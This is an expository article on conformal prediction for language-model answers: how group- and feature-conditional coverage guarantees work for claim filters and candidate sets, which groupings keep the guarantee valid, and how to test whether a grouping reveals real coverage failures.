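# Choosing the groups and features for conditional conformal coverage of language-model answers

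## What a conformal guarantee promises for a language model's answer

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting a stated error rate on the output of any predictive model, however it works. It dates from 1999, and researchers have recently applied it to language models, whose fluent answers are sometimes false. Someone grades the model's answers to a sample of questions, and the grades determine how cautious the system has to be. On new questions, the system withholds or adds enough material to be right with a probability the user chose beforehand, such as 90%.

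That 90% is an average over all the questions people ask. The guarantee can hold even if answers about obscure people or in less common languages are wrong far more than 10% of the time. Stronger versions hold within each group of questions, but only for groups that someone has specified.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The usual variant for language models, split conformal prediction, starts from a calibration set: n questions with graded answers that played no part in building the model or its confidence measure. Each graded answer then gets one number, its conformity score. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, define the score as, in effect, the lowest safe threshold: the smallest cutoff from which the output for that question is right. A question that the model handles well gets a low score, and a question on which it is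 confidently wrong gets a high one. (Much of the literature calls this a nonconformity score, because a high value means trouble.)

Next, the user picks a tolerated error rate α, sorts the n scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. That score becomes the threshold for every future question. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores.

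The proof relies on counting ranks. A new question also has a conformity score, although computing it requires grading the answer. Together with the 99 known scores, this makes 100. If the new question is one more of the same kind, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties). The score is at or below the threshold exactly when its rank is 90 or less, which happens with probability 90/100, and in that case the threshold is high enough for the output to be correct. Mohri and Hashimoto prove more generally that the probability of a correct output is at least 1 − α. It is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) when raising the threshold never makes a correct output wrong.

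Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, stress that the guarantee holds even with a very poor model and a small sample. The output, however, becomes less useful. The calibration set must also be large enough to give a finite threshold. With eight calibration questions and α = 0.1, the formula sets the threshold at the ninth smallest of eight scores. Since there is no ninth score, the threshold is infinite by convention, and the system has to return every candidate answer it has, or delete every claim.

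The argument requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration questions and the new question together would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one stream of questions meet this requirement, but calibrating on trivia and then answering medical questions violates it. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that current methods of filtering answers are not robust when the distribution shifts.

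The 0.90 is an average over both new questions and calibration sets, but a team that deploys a system has only one calibration set. For independent questions, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of the long-run coverage that one set produces. With n = 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, it is a Beta(90, 10) distribution, which has mean 0.90 and standard deviation 0.03. A team can therefore get coverage of 0.87 without making a mistake. With 999 questions, the standard deviation falls to about 0.01. Some methods account for this variation in the guarantee. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) uses a second parameter δ and requires the coverage from the calibration set actually drawn to reach the target with probability at least 1 − δ.

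### Two kinds of output

"Right" can mean two things, depending on the design. In the first design, the system returns a set of candidate answers, and the output is right if at least one of them is acceptable. Quach and colleagues sample answers from the model one at a time, reject any that have low estimated quality or are too similar to an earlier answer, and stop once a confidence score for the whole set is high enough. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) follows a simpler recipe. It samples a fixed number of answers, merges those that mean the same thing and keeps the ones that pass the threshold.

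A candidate set cannot contain the right answer if the model never samples it, whatever the threshold. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, drew 50 answers per question from several small open models and aimed for coverage of 0.9. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, Qwen3-8B produced the reference answer at least once for only 36.7% of the test questions, and coverage was also 0.367. On the TriviaQA benchmark, both figures were 0.811. In such cases a narrower guarantee still holds, restricted to questions whose right answer appeared in the samples. *MiRD* (2026) separates misses where sampling found no acceptable answer from misses where the threshold removed the acceptable ones. In a group of questions with low coverage, a better threshold can fix only the second kind.

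The other design, which Mohri and Hashimoto call conformal factuality, starts from one long answer and deletes the doubtful parts. In their implementation, GPT-4 writes the answer and splits it into separate claims. Each claim then gets a confidence value, which the version that worked best computes by sampling five more answers to the same question and counting how many contain the claim. The system keeps the claims whose confidence exceeds the threshold and merges them back into prose. The output counts as correct if it contains no false claim.

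Suppose a model answers a question about the Eiffel Tower with these five claims, and calibration has set the threshold at 0.70:

| Claim | Confidence | True? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tower stands in Paris. | 0.98 | yes | yes |
| Workers completed it in 1889. | 0.93 | yes | yes |
| Gustave Eiffel's company built it. | 0.88 | yes | yes |
| It was the world's tallest structure until 1950. | 0.62 | no | no |
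| It has three levels for visitors. | 0.55 | yes | no |

The filtered answer has three claims, all true, so this question counts as covered. Coverage is the share of questions whose filtered answers contain no false claims. Retention is the share of the original claims that survive, here three out of five, or 60%. The filter also removed the true claim about visitor levels, because its confidence score was lower than that of the false date. If this question had been in the calibration set, its conformity score would have been 0.62, the lowest threshold that removes the false claim. At a threshold of 0.50, retention would be 100% and the question would count as a miss. At 0.99, the answer would be empty and the question would count as covered, because an empty answer contains nothing false.

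That convention keeps the mathematics simple, but it means a coverage figure should always be read with the retention figure. In the original experiments, the trade-off looked favorable. Mohri and Hashimoto graded GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. On biographies, filtering raised the share of answers without a false claim from under a third to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, filtering raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims.

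Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, later applied the same kind of filter to medical questions. At a 90% target, the filter kept only 24% of the claims on average, and a better confidence measure raised this to 39%. For one answer about the shingles vaccine, the filter deleted nearly everything at the 90% target but kept almost the whole answer at a 63% target.

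The problem persists with a stronger model. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna in a system that searches for documents before it answers. Without filtering, 65% of its answers to Natural Questions contained only supported claims. At a 90% target, the filter kept 36% of the claims and left 51% of the answers non-empty. About 85% of those non-empty answers were fully supported, which is below the target. Overall coverage was still roughly 92%, because blank answers counted as successes and made up more than half of that figure. The samples are small (60 questions, repeatedly split into halves for calibration and testing), so the exact figures deserve little weight. But with any filter that counts blank answers as successes, those answers can raise overall coverage above the rate for non-empty answers.

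### What the average hides

Everything so far concerns marginal coverage, the average over all questions. Suppose the questions fall into two groups. The first makes up 70% of them and has coverage 0.93. The second makes up 30% and has coverage 0.83. The average is

0.70 × 0.93 + 0.30 × 0.83 = 0.651 + 0.249 = 0.900,

which is precisely what the guarantee requires. Out of 1,000 questions, the larger group produces 49 failures and the smaller one 51. Someone whose questions all come from the second group faces an error rate of 17%, while the system advertises 10%.

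Coverage for some questions can also fall below 0.83. If a tenth of the questions have no coverage and the rest have perfect coverage, the average is still 0.90. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, describes a predictor with a 5% error rate that errs for 10% of men and no women, and notes that both groups could be unhappy with the 5% figure. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor whose forecasts hold for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

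The gap arises because both groups share a single threshold. If one group's conformity scores tend to be higher, more of them lie above any common cutoff, and that group has more failures. Collecting more calibration questions does not close the gap, because it only brings the threshold closer to the 90% point of the pooled scores. The group with 0.93 coverage is also worse off, because its filter is stricter than a 90% target needs and deletes claims that could have stayed.

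Cherian and colleagues found that, even after filtering, a language model's answers were substantially less likely to be correct when their subjects were probably rare in its training text. Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, write more generally that one global threshold can under-cover hard prompts and over-cover easy ones.

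### Why coverage for every single question is out of reach

Ideally, the output for each individual question would be right with probability at least 1 − α. This is the strictest form of conditional coverage. Building on work by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee it without assumptions about the data.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. Let x be a question that the calibration set will almost surely not contain, and let y be any answer, however absurd. Suppose a second world is identical to the real one except that, with a tiny probability ε, the next question is x and its correct answer is y. A method that works in every possible world must include y in its output for x with probability at least 1 − α in this second world. A sample of n questions from the second world contains the planted question with probability at most nε, and otherwise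 it looks just like a sample from the real world. So in the real world the method must also include y with probability at least 1 − α − nε. Since ε can be as small as we like and y can be any answer, every possible answer must be in the output for x with probability at least 1 − α.

For a question with a fixed list of possible answers, Vovk's version implies that the set must contain, on average, at least 90% of the list when α = 0.1. Ignoring the data and returning the whole list 90% of the time would do as well. The same argument applies to claim filtering: because every claim in the answer to x could be false, the filter must return a blank at least 90% of the time in that case.

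Strictly, the theorem applies only to questions that each have probability zero, and a typed question can have positive probability because it is a finite string of characters. Vovk notes that a method can serve a recurring case by calibrating only on earlier occurrences of the same case. This exception is small, because a 90% target requires at least nine graded occurrences of the identical question, and the result holds only for that question. The other option is to assume that the distribution is smooth, so that similar questions have similar scores. Barber and colleagues point to a large literature that obtains conditional coverage this way as the sample grows without limit. The assumption is hard to defend for a language model, which may answer accurately about one village and invent facts about the next, and it is even harder to check.

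A natural compromise is to ask for coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of all questions, rather than for each single question. A crude way to get this is to hold the overall error rate to αδ, because a group with share δ and an error rate above α would push the overall rate above αδ. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, that means running the ordinary method at 99% instead of 90%. Barber and colleagues proved that essentially no method does better than this when the distribution is continuous and the method has to work for all distributions. Aiming for 99% would leave far fewer non-empty answers. In Rehman and Yeh's experiment on Natural Questions, raising the target from 90% to only 95% cut the share of non-empty answers from 51% to 17%.

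Requiring coverage for every group rules out useful guarantees, because the requirement then includes arbitrary collections of questions that happen to collect the model's mistakes, as well as sensible groups such as medical questions. If the requirement covers only a limited collection of groups, useful guarantees are possible, for instance by setting a separate threshold for each group. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists such group-conditional coverage among the feasible substitutes, together with conditions that use numerical features of the question instead of group labels.

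How limited the collection has to be depends on the amount of data. Barber and colleagues measure its richness by the largest number of data points from which its groups can pick out every possible subset. If that number is small compared with δn, their method comes close to the best intervals of its type. If it reaches 2n + 2 for typical points, which is 200 when n = 99, then under exchangeability the requirement is as hopeless as demanding coverage for all groups at once. Someone therefore has to choose which differences between questions to account for with the limited calibration data, and any group left out gets no additional guarantee.

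## How a grouping sets the threshold, and what information it may use

The system applies a threshold that depends on the question's group or features, rather than one threshold for every question. The strength of the coverage guarantee depends on how the method sets these thresholds, and whether the guarantee holds at all depends on what information the grouping uses.

### One threshold for each group

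The simplest grouping puts every question in exactly one group, such as its language. The system repeats the split conformal procedure inside each group, using only that group's calibration questions to set its threshold. This method is called Mondrian conformal prediction, after the non-overlapping rectangles in Piet Mondrian's paintings (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025, *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*).

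The counting argument applies within each group, so each group's coverage is at least 1 − α. Vovk proved this for any rule that sorts questions into categories without depending on the calibration set. In the earlier example, where one group had coverage 0.93 and the other 0.83, separate thresholds would loosen the filter for the first group and tighten it for the second until both were near 0.90.

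Grouping leaves less calibration data for setting each threshold. Suppose 99 calibration questions split into groups of 70 and 29. At a 90% target, the thresholds are the 64th and 27th smallest scores in their respective groups. Across calibration sets, long-run coverage has a standard deviation of about 0.05 for the smaller group, compared with 0.03 for the pooled set. Splitting the questions as evenly as possible into twelve groups would leave most groups with only eight questions, too few for a finite threshold at that target. Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, identify two practical problems with group-wise calibration: this fragmentation of the data, and the fact that the relevant groups are often unknown in advance.

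### Groups that overlap

Many groupings people care about have overlapping groups. A request for a biography of a female Brazilian chemist belongs to at least three groups, whose thresholds will usually differ. One could make the groups disjoint by crossing all the attributes, but ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 cells. Even if every cell were equally common, nine questions per cell would require more than 9,000 graded answers. Barber and colleagues instead compute a threshold for every group and apply the most cautious of those that fit the question. This is valid, but Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* that it systematically over-covers, so a claim filter would delete more than necessary.

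Jung and colleagues instead let the groups share one formula. The threshold for a question is a starting value plus an adjustment for every group to which the question belongs:

t(x) = t₀(x) + the sum of λ_g over all groups g that contain x.

With a starting value of 0.60 and adjustments of +0.05 for women, +0.10 for Brazilians and −0.03 for chemists, the filter for this biography would use a threshold of 0.72. The method chooses all the adjustments together so that each group gets the intended coverage. It needs only one adjustment per group, however many combinations of groups occur.

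Their second algorithm also makes coverage hold among questions that receive the same threshold. This prevents it from satisfying a 90% group guarantee trivially, by returning every candidate answer for 90% of the group's questions and nothing for the other 10%. The algorithm searches for a combination of group and threshold value where coverage is off target, adjusts the threshold for those questions, and repeats. Jung and colleagues call coverage that holds given both the group and the threshold "multivalid".

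Unlike the Mondrian guarantee, the guarantees for both algorithms hold with high probability for the calibration set actually drawn, up to an error that shrinks as the set grows. *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning* (2023) notes that multivalid guarantees need additional smoothness conditions on the distribution of scores. In the original bounds for overlapping groups, the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of questions per group, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Bairaktari and colleagues improved this to the square root, so halving the error takes four times as much. An earlier lower bound by other researchers implies that this is the best possible rate.

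Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, applied these methods to language-model biographies of people in overlapping demographic groups. Their repeated-correction variant finds the group with the largest squared coverage error, weighted by the group's size, and gives all its members the threshold that suits that group. A person in two groups therefore ends up with the threshold of whichever group the algorithm corrected last. Liu and Wu found the theoretical stopping rule for this kind of procedure too conservative and instead stopped when they saw no further improvement on the calibration set, so the evidence for their version is experimental.

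### A threshold that varies with features

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, generalized the idea from groups to any fixed list of features. Their method rests on quantile regression, which fits a chosen percentile of the data where ordinary regression fits the mean. For a threshold t and a conformity score s, it uses the "pinball" loss:

(1 − α)(s − t) if s is above t, and α(t − s) if s is below t.

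With α = 0.1, a score above the threshold costs nine times as much per unit of distance as a score below it. The total cost is therefore lowest when about one score in ten lies above. Fitting a single constant this way reproduces ordinary split conformal prediction. Gibbs and colleagues replace the constant with a linear function of the features, g(x) = β₁φ₁(x) + … + β_dφ_d(x), where φ₁ is usually the constant 1. The functions that one can write in this form make up a class F, and the guarantee is

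E[f(X)(1{covered} − (1 − α))] = 0 for every f in F.

Here X is the new question, 1{covered} equals 1 if its output is right and 0 otherwise, and the expectation averages over calibration sets and new questions. The condition is marginal coverage when F contains only constants. If F contained every function, the condition would require coverage for each single question, which cannot be achieved.

This works because the regression includes the new question along with the n calibration questions, using a hypothetical value S in place of its unknown score. The threshold is the largest S that does not exceed the fitted value g(X) for the new question. Gibbs and colleagues give an algorithm that finds this threshold without refitting for every possible S.

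To see why the condition follows, set S to the new question's true score. At the best fit, moving g slightly in the direction of any f in F cannot reduce the total loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Σ f(Xᵢ)(1{Sᵢ ≤ g(Xᵢ)} − (1 − α)) = 0,

where the sum runs over all n + 1 questions. Because the questions are exchangeable and the fit treats them alike, every term has the same expected value. The expected values add up to zero, so each is zero, including the one for the new question. (The argument ignores scores that lie exactly on the fitted function. A randomized threshold deals with those, and without randomization the method errs toward too much coverage.)

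Group coverage is a special case. Let f(x) be 1 if x belongs to group G and 0 otherwise. The condition then reads

P(G) × (coverage in G − (1 − α)) = 0,

so coverage in G is exactly 1 − α. One such indicator per group suffices, and the groups may overlap. Without randomization, coverage in G lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + |𝒢|/((n + 1)P(G)), where |𝒢| is the number of groups. For five groups, 999 calibration questions and a group that makes up 10% of questions, the excess can reach 5/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.05. The upper limit also assumes that scores vary continuously. A confidence score that counts how many of five resampled answers contain a claim takes only a handful of values, so ties can push coverage higher still.

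Jung and colleagues fit almost the same regression but leave out the new question, so one fit serves all future questions and much less computation is needed. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, though, this version noticeably under-covered once the number of features reached 5% or 10% of the number of calibration questions, while the version that includes the new question stayed close to the target.

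#### What a numerical feature guarantees

A numerical feature gives much less than an indicator does. Suppose a difficulty rating v takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and F contains the constant 1 and v itself. Coverage could then look like this:

| Difficulty v | Share of questions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.95 |

The plain average is 0.90, so the condition from the constant feature holds. Weighting by v gives (0 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.80 + 2 × 0.95)/(0 + 1 + 2) = 2.70/3 = 0.90, so the second condition also holds. Yet the third of the questions with v = 1 have an error rate of 20%, twice the advertised rate. The two conditions only rule out a linear trend of coverage in v. Adding v² to the features would rule out this pattern, because three conditions on three values fix the coverage at each value. Fixing the coverage at every value of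 a feature with thousands of distinct values would take thousands of conditions.

The guarantee can be read as a statement about changes in the mix of questions. Gibbs and colleagues show that coverage is at least 1 − α when the frequency of each question is multiplied by f, for any non-negative f in F. If the feature is the number of views of a person's Wikipedia page, one such mix picks people in proportion to their page views. Celebrities dominate this average, so a filter can satisfy it while failing on nearly everyone obscure. With the constant also in F, the guarantee extends to mixes that favor low view counts, such as weights of "maximum views minus views", but these still spread over a wide range of popularity. In their experiment on biographies, Cherian and colleagues used a constant, the view count, its square and its cube, which fixes four averages. The theorem does not guarantee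 any accuracy they found within narrow bands of popularity.

The same caution applies to the work of Ye and colleagues, who use this regression to select among sampled answers. Their theorem on "conditional coverage" concerns mixes of questions reweighted by non-negative functions in the class. A second theorem holds with high probability for the particular calibration set used, but it guarantees coverage only on average over all questions.

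Bairaktari and colleagues extend the idea to partial membership, for cases where nobody has recorded an attribute but a model can estimate it. If f(x) is the estimated probability that a question concerns a woman, the guarantee holds for an average that weights questions by that probability. This is the same as a guarantee for questions about women only if every estimate is correct and is either 0 or 1.

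Coverage at each value of a numerical feature can still be close to the target if the true 90% point of the conformity scores happens to follow the fitted function. *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) splits the shortfall into error in estimating the score, error from the finite calibration set, and a mismatch between the method's target threshold and the one the condition requires. More calibration data shrinks the second part, but if the method fits a straight line to a curved relationship, the third remains no matter how many questions someone grades.

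A conditioning variable can also affect the confidence score while the threshold stays the same for every input. Zhong and colleagues estimate the distribution of conformity scores for each input, convert each score to a percentile of that distribution, and apply one threshold to all the percentiles. If the estimated distributions were exactly right, coverage would be equal in all groups. They never are, so the theorem guarantees only overall coverage, and any improvement within groups must be tested by experiment.

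### Sorting groupings by the information they use

All of these methods can work with a bad grouping, in the sense that the stated guarantee holds even if the groups are pointless. They cannot work with a grouping that treats calibration questions differently from the new one. And if the system cannot compute the group of a new question, it has no way of picking the threshold. Groupings differ on both counts according to what they use:

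| Information | Example | Known for a new question? | Does the guarantee survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | Language | Yes, before the model answers | Yes |
| Question and answer | Length of the answer | Yes, once the model has answered | Yes |
| Confidence score | Average confidence of the claims | Yes, once the system has scored the answer | Yes, with a narrower meaning |
| Calibration grades | Cut point chosen to retain more claims | Yes | Not without separate data |
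| Correct answer | Whether the model was right | No, though a system can sometimes test each candidate | Only in special cases |

#### The question, and then the answer

A grouping that uses only the question is the least problematic. It can use topic and language labels, the question's length, and its perplexity under a fixed language model, which is higher when the wording is less probable under that model. The guarantee then has its most natural meaning, which is that at least 90% of outputs are right among questions of this kind. A user can know the group before the model answers.

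Some features are hard to obtain for a new question. Cherian and colleagues' medical experiment uses each question's source dataset as a feature, but a question that a patient types into a chatbot has no source dataset. To use page views, the system must identify the person the question is about. Clusters raise a subtler problem. Computing their centers from the calibration questions, even without using grades, means that those questions have influenced the groups and the new question has not. Computing the centers from other questions avoids this.

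A grouping can also use the model's answer. The proof still holds because the system answers the new question in the same way as it answered the calibration questions. Cherian and colleagues define their features as functions of both the prompt and the response. But a guarantee for long answers then covers the questions that this model, with these settings, happened to answer at length. A question may move to another group if the user asks it again, and a new version of the model changes which questions are in each group.

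A grouping that uses the answer must use the original answer, before filtering. Whether anything is left after filtering depends on the threshold, which depends on the calibration grades. A guarantee for long answers therefore does not extend to the group of non-empty filtered answers, which are the ones readers see.

#### Groups built from the confidence score

An endogenous grouping is built from the same confidence score that the threshold applies to. Two of the features in Cherian and colleagues' medical experiment are endogenous, namely the mean and standard deviation of the confidence scores for an answer's claims. The system can compute both for a new answer without any grading, and the guarantee still holds.

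What it now describes is mostly the score. Take a claim filter with a single threshold of 0.70 and overall coverage of 0.90, and suppose that 40% of answers have no claim with confidence above 0.70. The filter deletes everything in those answers, so they all count as covered. The other 60% must then have coverage of

(0.90 − 0.40)/0.60 = 0.83.

Sorting answers by their most confident claim gives coverage of 1 in one group and 0.83 in the other because of how the groups are defined. The gap would appear even if the questions in both groups were identical in subject, language and difficulty, so it does not show that the model is weaker on the second group's questions.

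Separate thresholds for these groups are still reasonable. They would let some claims through in the low-confidence group and tighten the filter in the high-confidence group, where all the failures are. The guarantee would then be that confidence means roughly the same thing at both levels. Failures could still fall mainly on, say, questions about rare diseases, because a high-confidence group can meet its target on average while one subject within it does badly. Later evidence on difficulty bins will need to be checked for this problem.

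#### Cut points tuned on calibration grades

In the standard methods, the rule that assigns questions to groups must not depend on the calibration grades, which are used to set every threshold. This requirement is easy to break without noticing, for instance by trying several numbers of clusters and keeping the one with the best calibration results, or by merging groups whose thresholds look similar.

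A small example shows the size of the damage. Suppose a team groups questions by length, which is unrelated to accuracy. Its calibration set has nine short questions, nine long ones and none of medium length. At a 90% target, each group's threshold is the highest of its nine scores. The team must still choose the cut point between short and long, which determines which group medium-length questions join. It compares the two thresholds and places the cut point so that these questions join the group with the lower threshold, because that retains more claims.

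With a cut point fixed beforehand, a new medium question would be one of ten interchangeable scores, and it would exceed the other nine with probability 1/10. With the tuned cut point, the output is wrong if the new score exceeds all nine short scores or all nine long scores. Each of these has probability 1/10. Both happen together when the new score is the largest of all 19, which has probability 1/19. The error rate is therefore

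1/10 + 1/10 − 1/19 = 0.147,

and coverage is 0.853 instead of 0.90. If the team had ten such groups and sent a new question to whichever had the lowest threshold, coverage would fall to 0.73. Larger groups soften the effect, because their thresholds vary less: with two groups of 99, coverage would be about 0.88.

The proof fails because the calibration scores influenced the choice of group and the new score did not, so the new question is no longer interchangeable with the nine it is ranked against. The team can fix this by splitting the data, using one set of graded questions to place the cut point and a fresh set to compute the thresholds. The first set may have led to a poor cut point, but given that cut point, the fresh scores and the new score are interchangeable again, and coverage returns to 0.90. This requires twice as many graded questions.

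The grouping's independence from the calibration data matters more than the order of the steps. Vovk's definition lets an example's category depend on the training data but not on the calibration data. Min and colleagues likewise assume that the conditioning variable is independent of the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the earlier data, the calibration set and the new question need only be exchangeable as one collection, which a random split of a single dataset achieves.

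Recent methods follow this pattern by calibrating on separate data. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) forms groups by cutting the predictions of an auxiliary model at values such as 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and calibrates on a second fold of the data. Zhong and colleagues use two parts of their training data to learn the grouping and the score distributions, and keep a third set for calibration. Cherian and colleagues used 1,421 medical questions to tune the confidence score and to learn the highest probability of correctness the system could state for each question. They then calibrated on 2,354 others and tested on 500.

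That experiment also illustrates that a split alone is not sufficient. The stated probability varied from question to question, and it was meaningful only if the features included it. In a simulation with 1,000 calibration points, Cherian and colleagues used only a constant as a feature, and the true coverage was unrelated to the stated probability. Adding the stated probability as a feature made the two match.

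Another way to restore symmetry is to include the new question when forming the groups. Gibbs and colleagues do this for the coefficients of their threshold function. This approach avoids giving up data, but if the grouping rule is learned from grades, the system would have to rebuild the groups for every possible grading of the new answer, which is rarely practical with a language model.

#### Groups that need the correct answer

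The clearest case of leakage is grouping answers by whether they were right. If 650 of a model's 1,000 answers contain no false claim, then before any filtering, coverage is 1 for those 650 and 0 for the other 350. This is the largest possible gap between groups, and it would appear for any model that gives both right and wrong answers.

In theory, calibrating each group separately would give the first group a threshold that lets every claim through and the second a strict one. But a new question arrives without a grade, so the system cannot determine which threshold to use, and if it could, it would not need a filter. It could apply the strict threshold to every answer. Coverage would then be at least 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.90 = 0.965, well above the target, but the filter would delete many true claims from answers that had no errors. If a model is trained on separate data to predict from the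 question whether the answer will be right, its predictions are a legitimate way to group questions.

Some groupings that depend on the correct answer are usable when the system returns a set of candidates, because Vovk's method tests each candidate as though it were correct. For yes-or-no questions, the method computes one threshold from the calibration questions whose correct answer is "yes" and another from those whose correct answer is "no". Suppose the conformity score is 1 minus the model's probability for an answer, and the thresholds are 0.40 for "yes" and 0.70 for "no". The "no" threshold is higher because the model gives "no" too little probability. If a new question gets a probability of 0.62 for "yes" and 0.38 for "no", the scores are 0.38 and 0.62. Each score is below the threshold for its answer, so the system returns both answers.

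The guarantee holds because the correct candidate is always compared with the threshold for its own group. Among questions whose true answer is "no", at least 90% of the sets contain "no". Bairaktari and colleagues extend this to overlapping groups, with a threshold that depends on both the question and the candidate. For open-ended questions, the group could be the type of answer, such as a date or a person, because the system can determine the type from each candidate. The group cannot be based on whether a candidate matches the reference answer, because the system cannot determine that from the candidate.

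A claim filter cannot do this, because it applies one threshold to a whole answer and has no short list of possible truths to try in turn. If the groups are based on, for example, the length of the reference answer, the filter has to use the most cautious threshold of all the groups.

Benchmarks make this kind of leakage easy because the file that holds the questions usually also holds the reference answers, and often the number of false claims or the model's success rate over repeated attempts at the same question. Someone writing the code that forms the groups can mistake any of these for a usable measure of difficulty. They can help describe where a system failed in a test, but a deployed filter has none of them when a question comes in.

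## How to tell whether a grouping finds a real failure

A useful grouping separates questions on which a single threshold fails too often from questions on which it is stricter than necessary. Grouping questions by their first letter would not be useful, even though a team could promise 90% coverage for every letter. A team can measure whether a grouping makes this separation before setting separate thresholds, but small test groups often appear to show failures that are not real.

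### Coverage as a point on a curve

Suppose the system applies one global threshold t to every question. An output is right exactly when the question's conformity score is at or below t, so coverage in group g is

F_g(t) = the share of conformity scores in group g that are at or below t.

As t increases, F_g(t) traces a rising curve, the cumulative distribution of the group's scores. If p_g is the share of all questions that fall in group g, and the groups do not overlap, calibration picks t so that, apart from sampling error,

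Σ p_g F_g(t) = 1 − α.

If every group's curve has the same height at t, that height is 1 − α. Separate thresholds would then all land near t, and grouping would only make them noisier. If one group's curve is below 1 − α at t, that group is undercovered and some other group has more coverage than it needs. Differences elsewhere on the curves don't affect coverage, so one group can have a higher average score or a wider spread and still have a fraction 1 − α of its scores below t.

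If a group's curve stays within ε of the pooled curve, the group's coverage under the shared threshold is at least 1 − α − ε. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites this bound. In the opposite case, simulated in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022), outcomes were much noisier in one group than in another, and a single threshold under-covered the noisy group and over-covered the less noisy one.

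Low accuracy in a group does not prove that its curve is low at t. An answer with no false claims has the lowest possible conformity score, because the filter does not have to delete anything. The model's accuracy before filtering is therefore the height of the same curve at its far left end, F_g(0), which can differ between groups even if the curves meet at t. To see what connects the two heights, let e_g be the share of the group's answers that contain a false claim, and h_g(t) the share of those answers in which at least one false claim survives the filter. Then

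1 − F_g(t) = e_g × h_g(t).

Here are three invented groups:

| Group | Answers with a false claim | Share of those in which one survives | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 1/3 | 0.90 |
| B | 60% | 1/6 | 0.90 |
| C | 30% | 2/3 | 0.80 |

The model makes errors twice as often in group B as in group A, but coverage is the same in both because the false claims in B tend to have low confidence scores, so the filter removes more of them. Group C is as accurate as A but has twice as many coverage failures. Someone who looked for coverage failures by comparing accuracy would pick B and overlook C.

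With perfect information about each claim, no grouping would find a failure. Noh and colleagues consider a filter that ranks claims by their probability of being true and keeps adding them while the product of their probabilities stays above the threshold. If the probabilities are exactly right and errors in different claims are independent, this product is the probability that all the kept claims are true. With some randomization at the cutoff, every question then has the same coverage, so F_g is the same curve for every group.

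The usual filter, which judges each claim separately, lacks this property even when its confidence scores are perfect. Suppose one answer has two claims and another has twenty, each claim independently has a 0.95 probability of being true, and the threshold is 0.90. The filter keeps every claim, but the shorter answer is entirely true with probability 0.95² = 0.90, and the longer one with probability 0.95²⁰ = 0.36. Groupings related to answer length can therefore expose failures of such a filter, whatever the questions are about.

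### How chance produces a bad group

F_g(t) is a long-run share, and a test only estimates it. Suppose 2,000 test questions each have a true coverage of 0.90 and are split at random into 20 groups of 100. Each group's observed coverage then has a standard deviation of 0.03, and the lowest of the 20 is about 0.84 on average. A report that highlighted the worst group would show an error rate of about 16%, even though every group's true error rate is 10%.

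An ordinary significance test does not prevent this mistake. If someone names one group in advance and observes coverage of 0.83, chance alone would produce a result that low only 2% of the time. But the worst of 20 random groups has coverage of 0.83 or less about 34% of the time. Chance becomes an unlikely explanation only if the worst coverage is 0.80 or less, which happens in about 4% of such random groupings. Larger groups reduce the problem, and with 500 test questions in each, the expected worst coverage rises to about 0.87.

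Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) show in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* that this bias is general. On average, the lowest observed coverage is at most the lowest true coverage, and it is lower whenever chance affects which group has the lowest observed coverage. The bias grows when a program searches many possible groups. In one of their simulations, the prediction sets had exactly 90% coverage for every input, but a search over slices of an eight-dimensional input space reported a worst slice with 79% coverage.

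The same simulation shows how a grouping can miss a large failure. In a second set of predictions, coverage varied with one of the eight input features and deviated from 90% by 9.8 percentage points on average. Braun and colleagues grouped 1,500 test points by k-means clustering, which puts nearby points together. The worst cluster had coverage of 86.8%, compared with 88.1% for the worst cluster when the predictions had no failure. The clusters differed mainly in the seven features that did not affect coverage, so each cluster mixed inputs with high and low coverage. Finding similar coverage across one set of groups therefore does not establish that coverage is even across inputs.

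### Testing a proposed grouping

The test questions must play no part in setting the threshold or choosing the groups. A team can search for the worst group on one half of the test data and measure that group's coverage on the other half. The second measurement is unbiased because it excludes the answers whose chance variation influenced the choice of group. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) describes this remedy for searches over slices of the input space.

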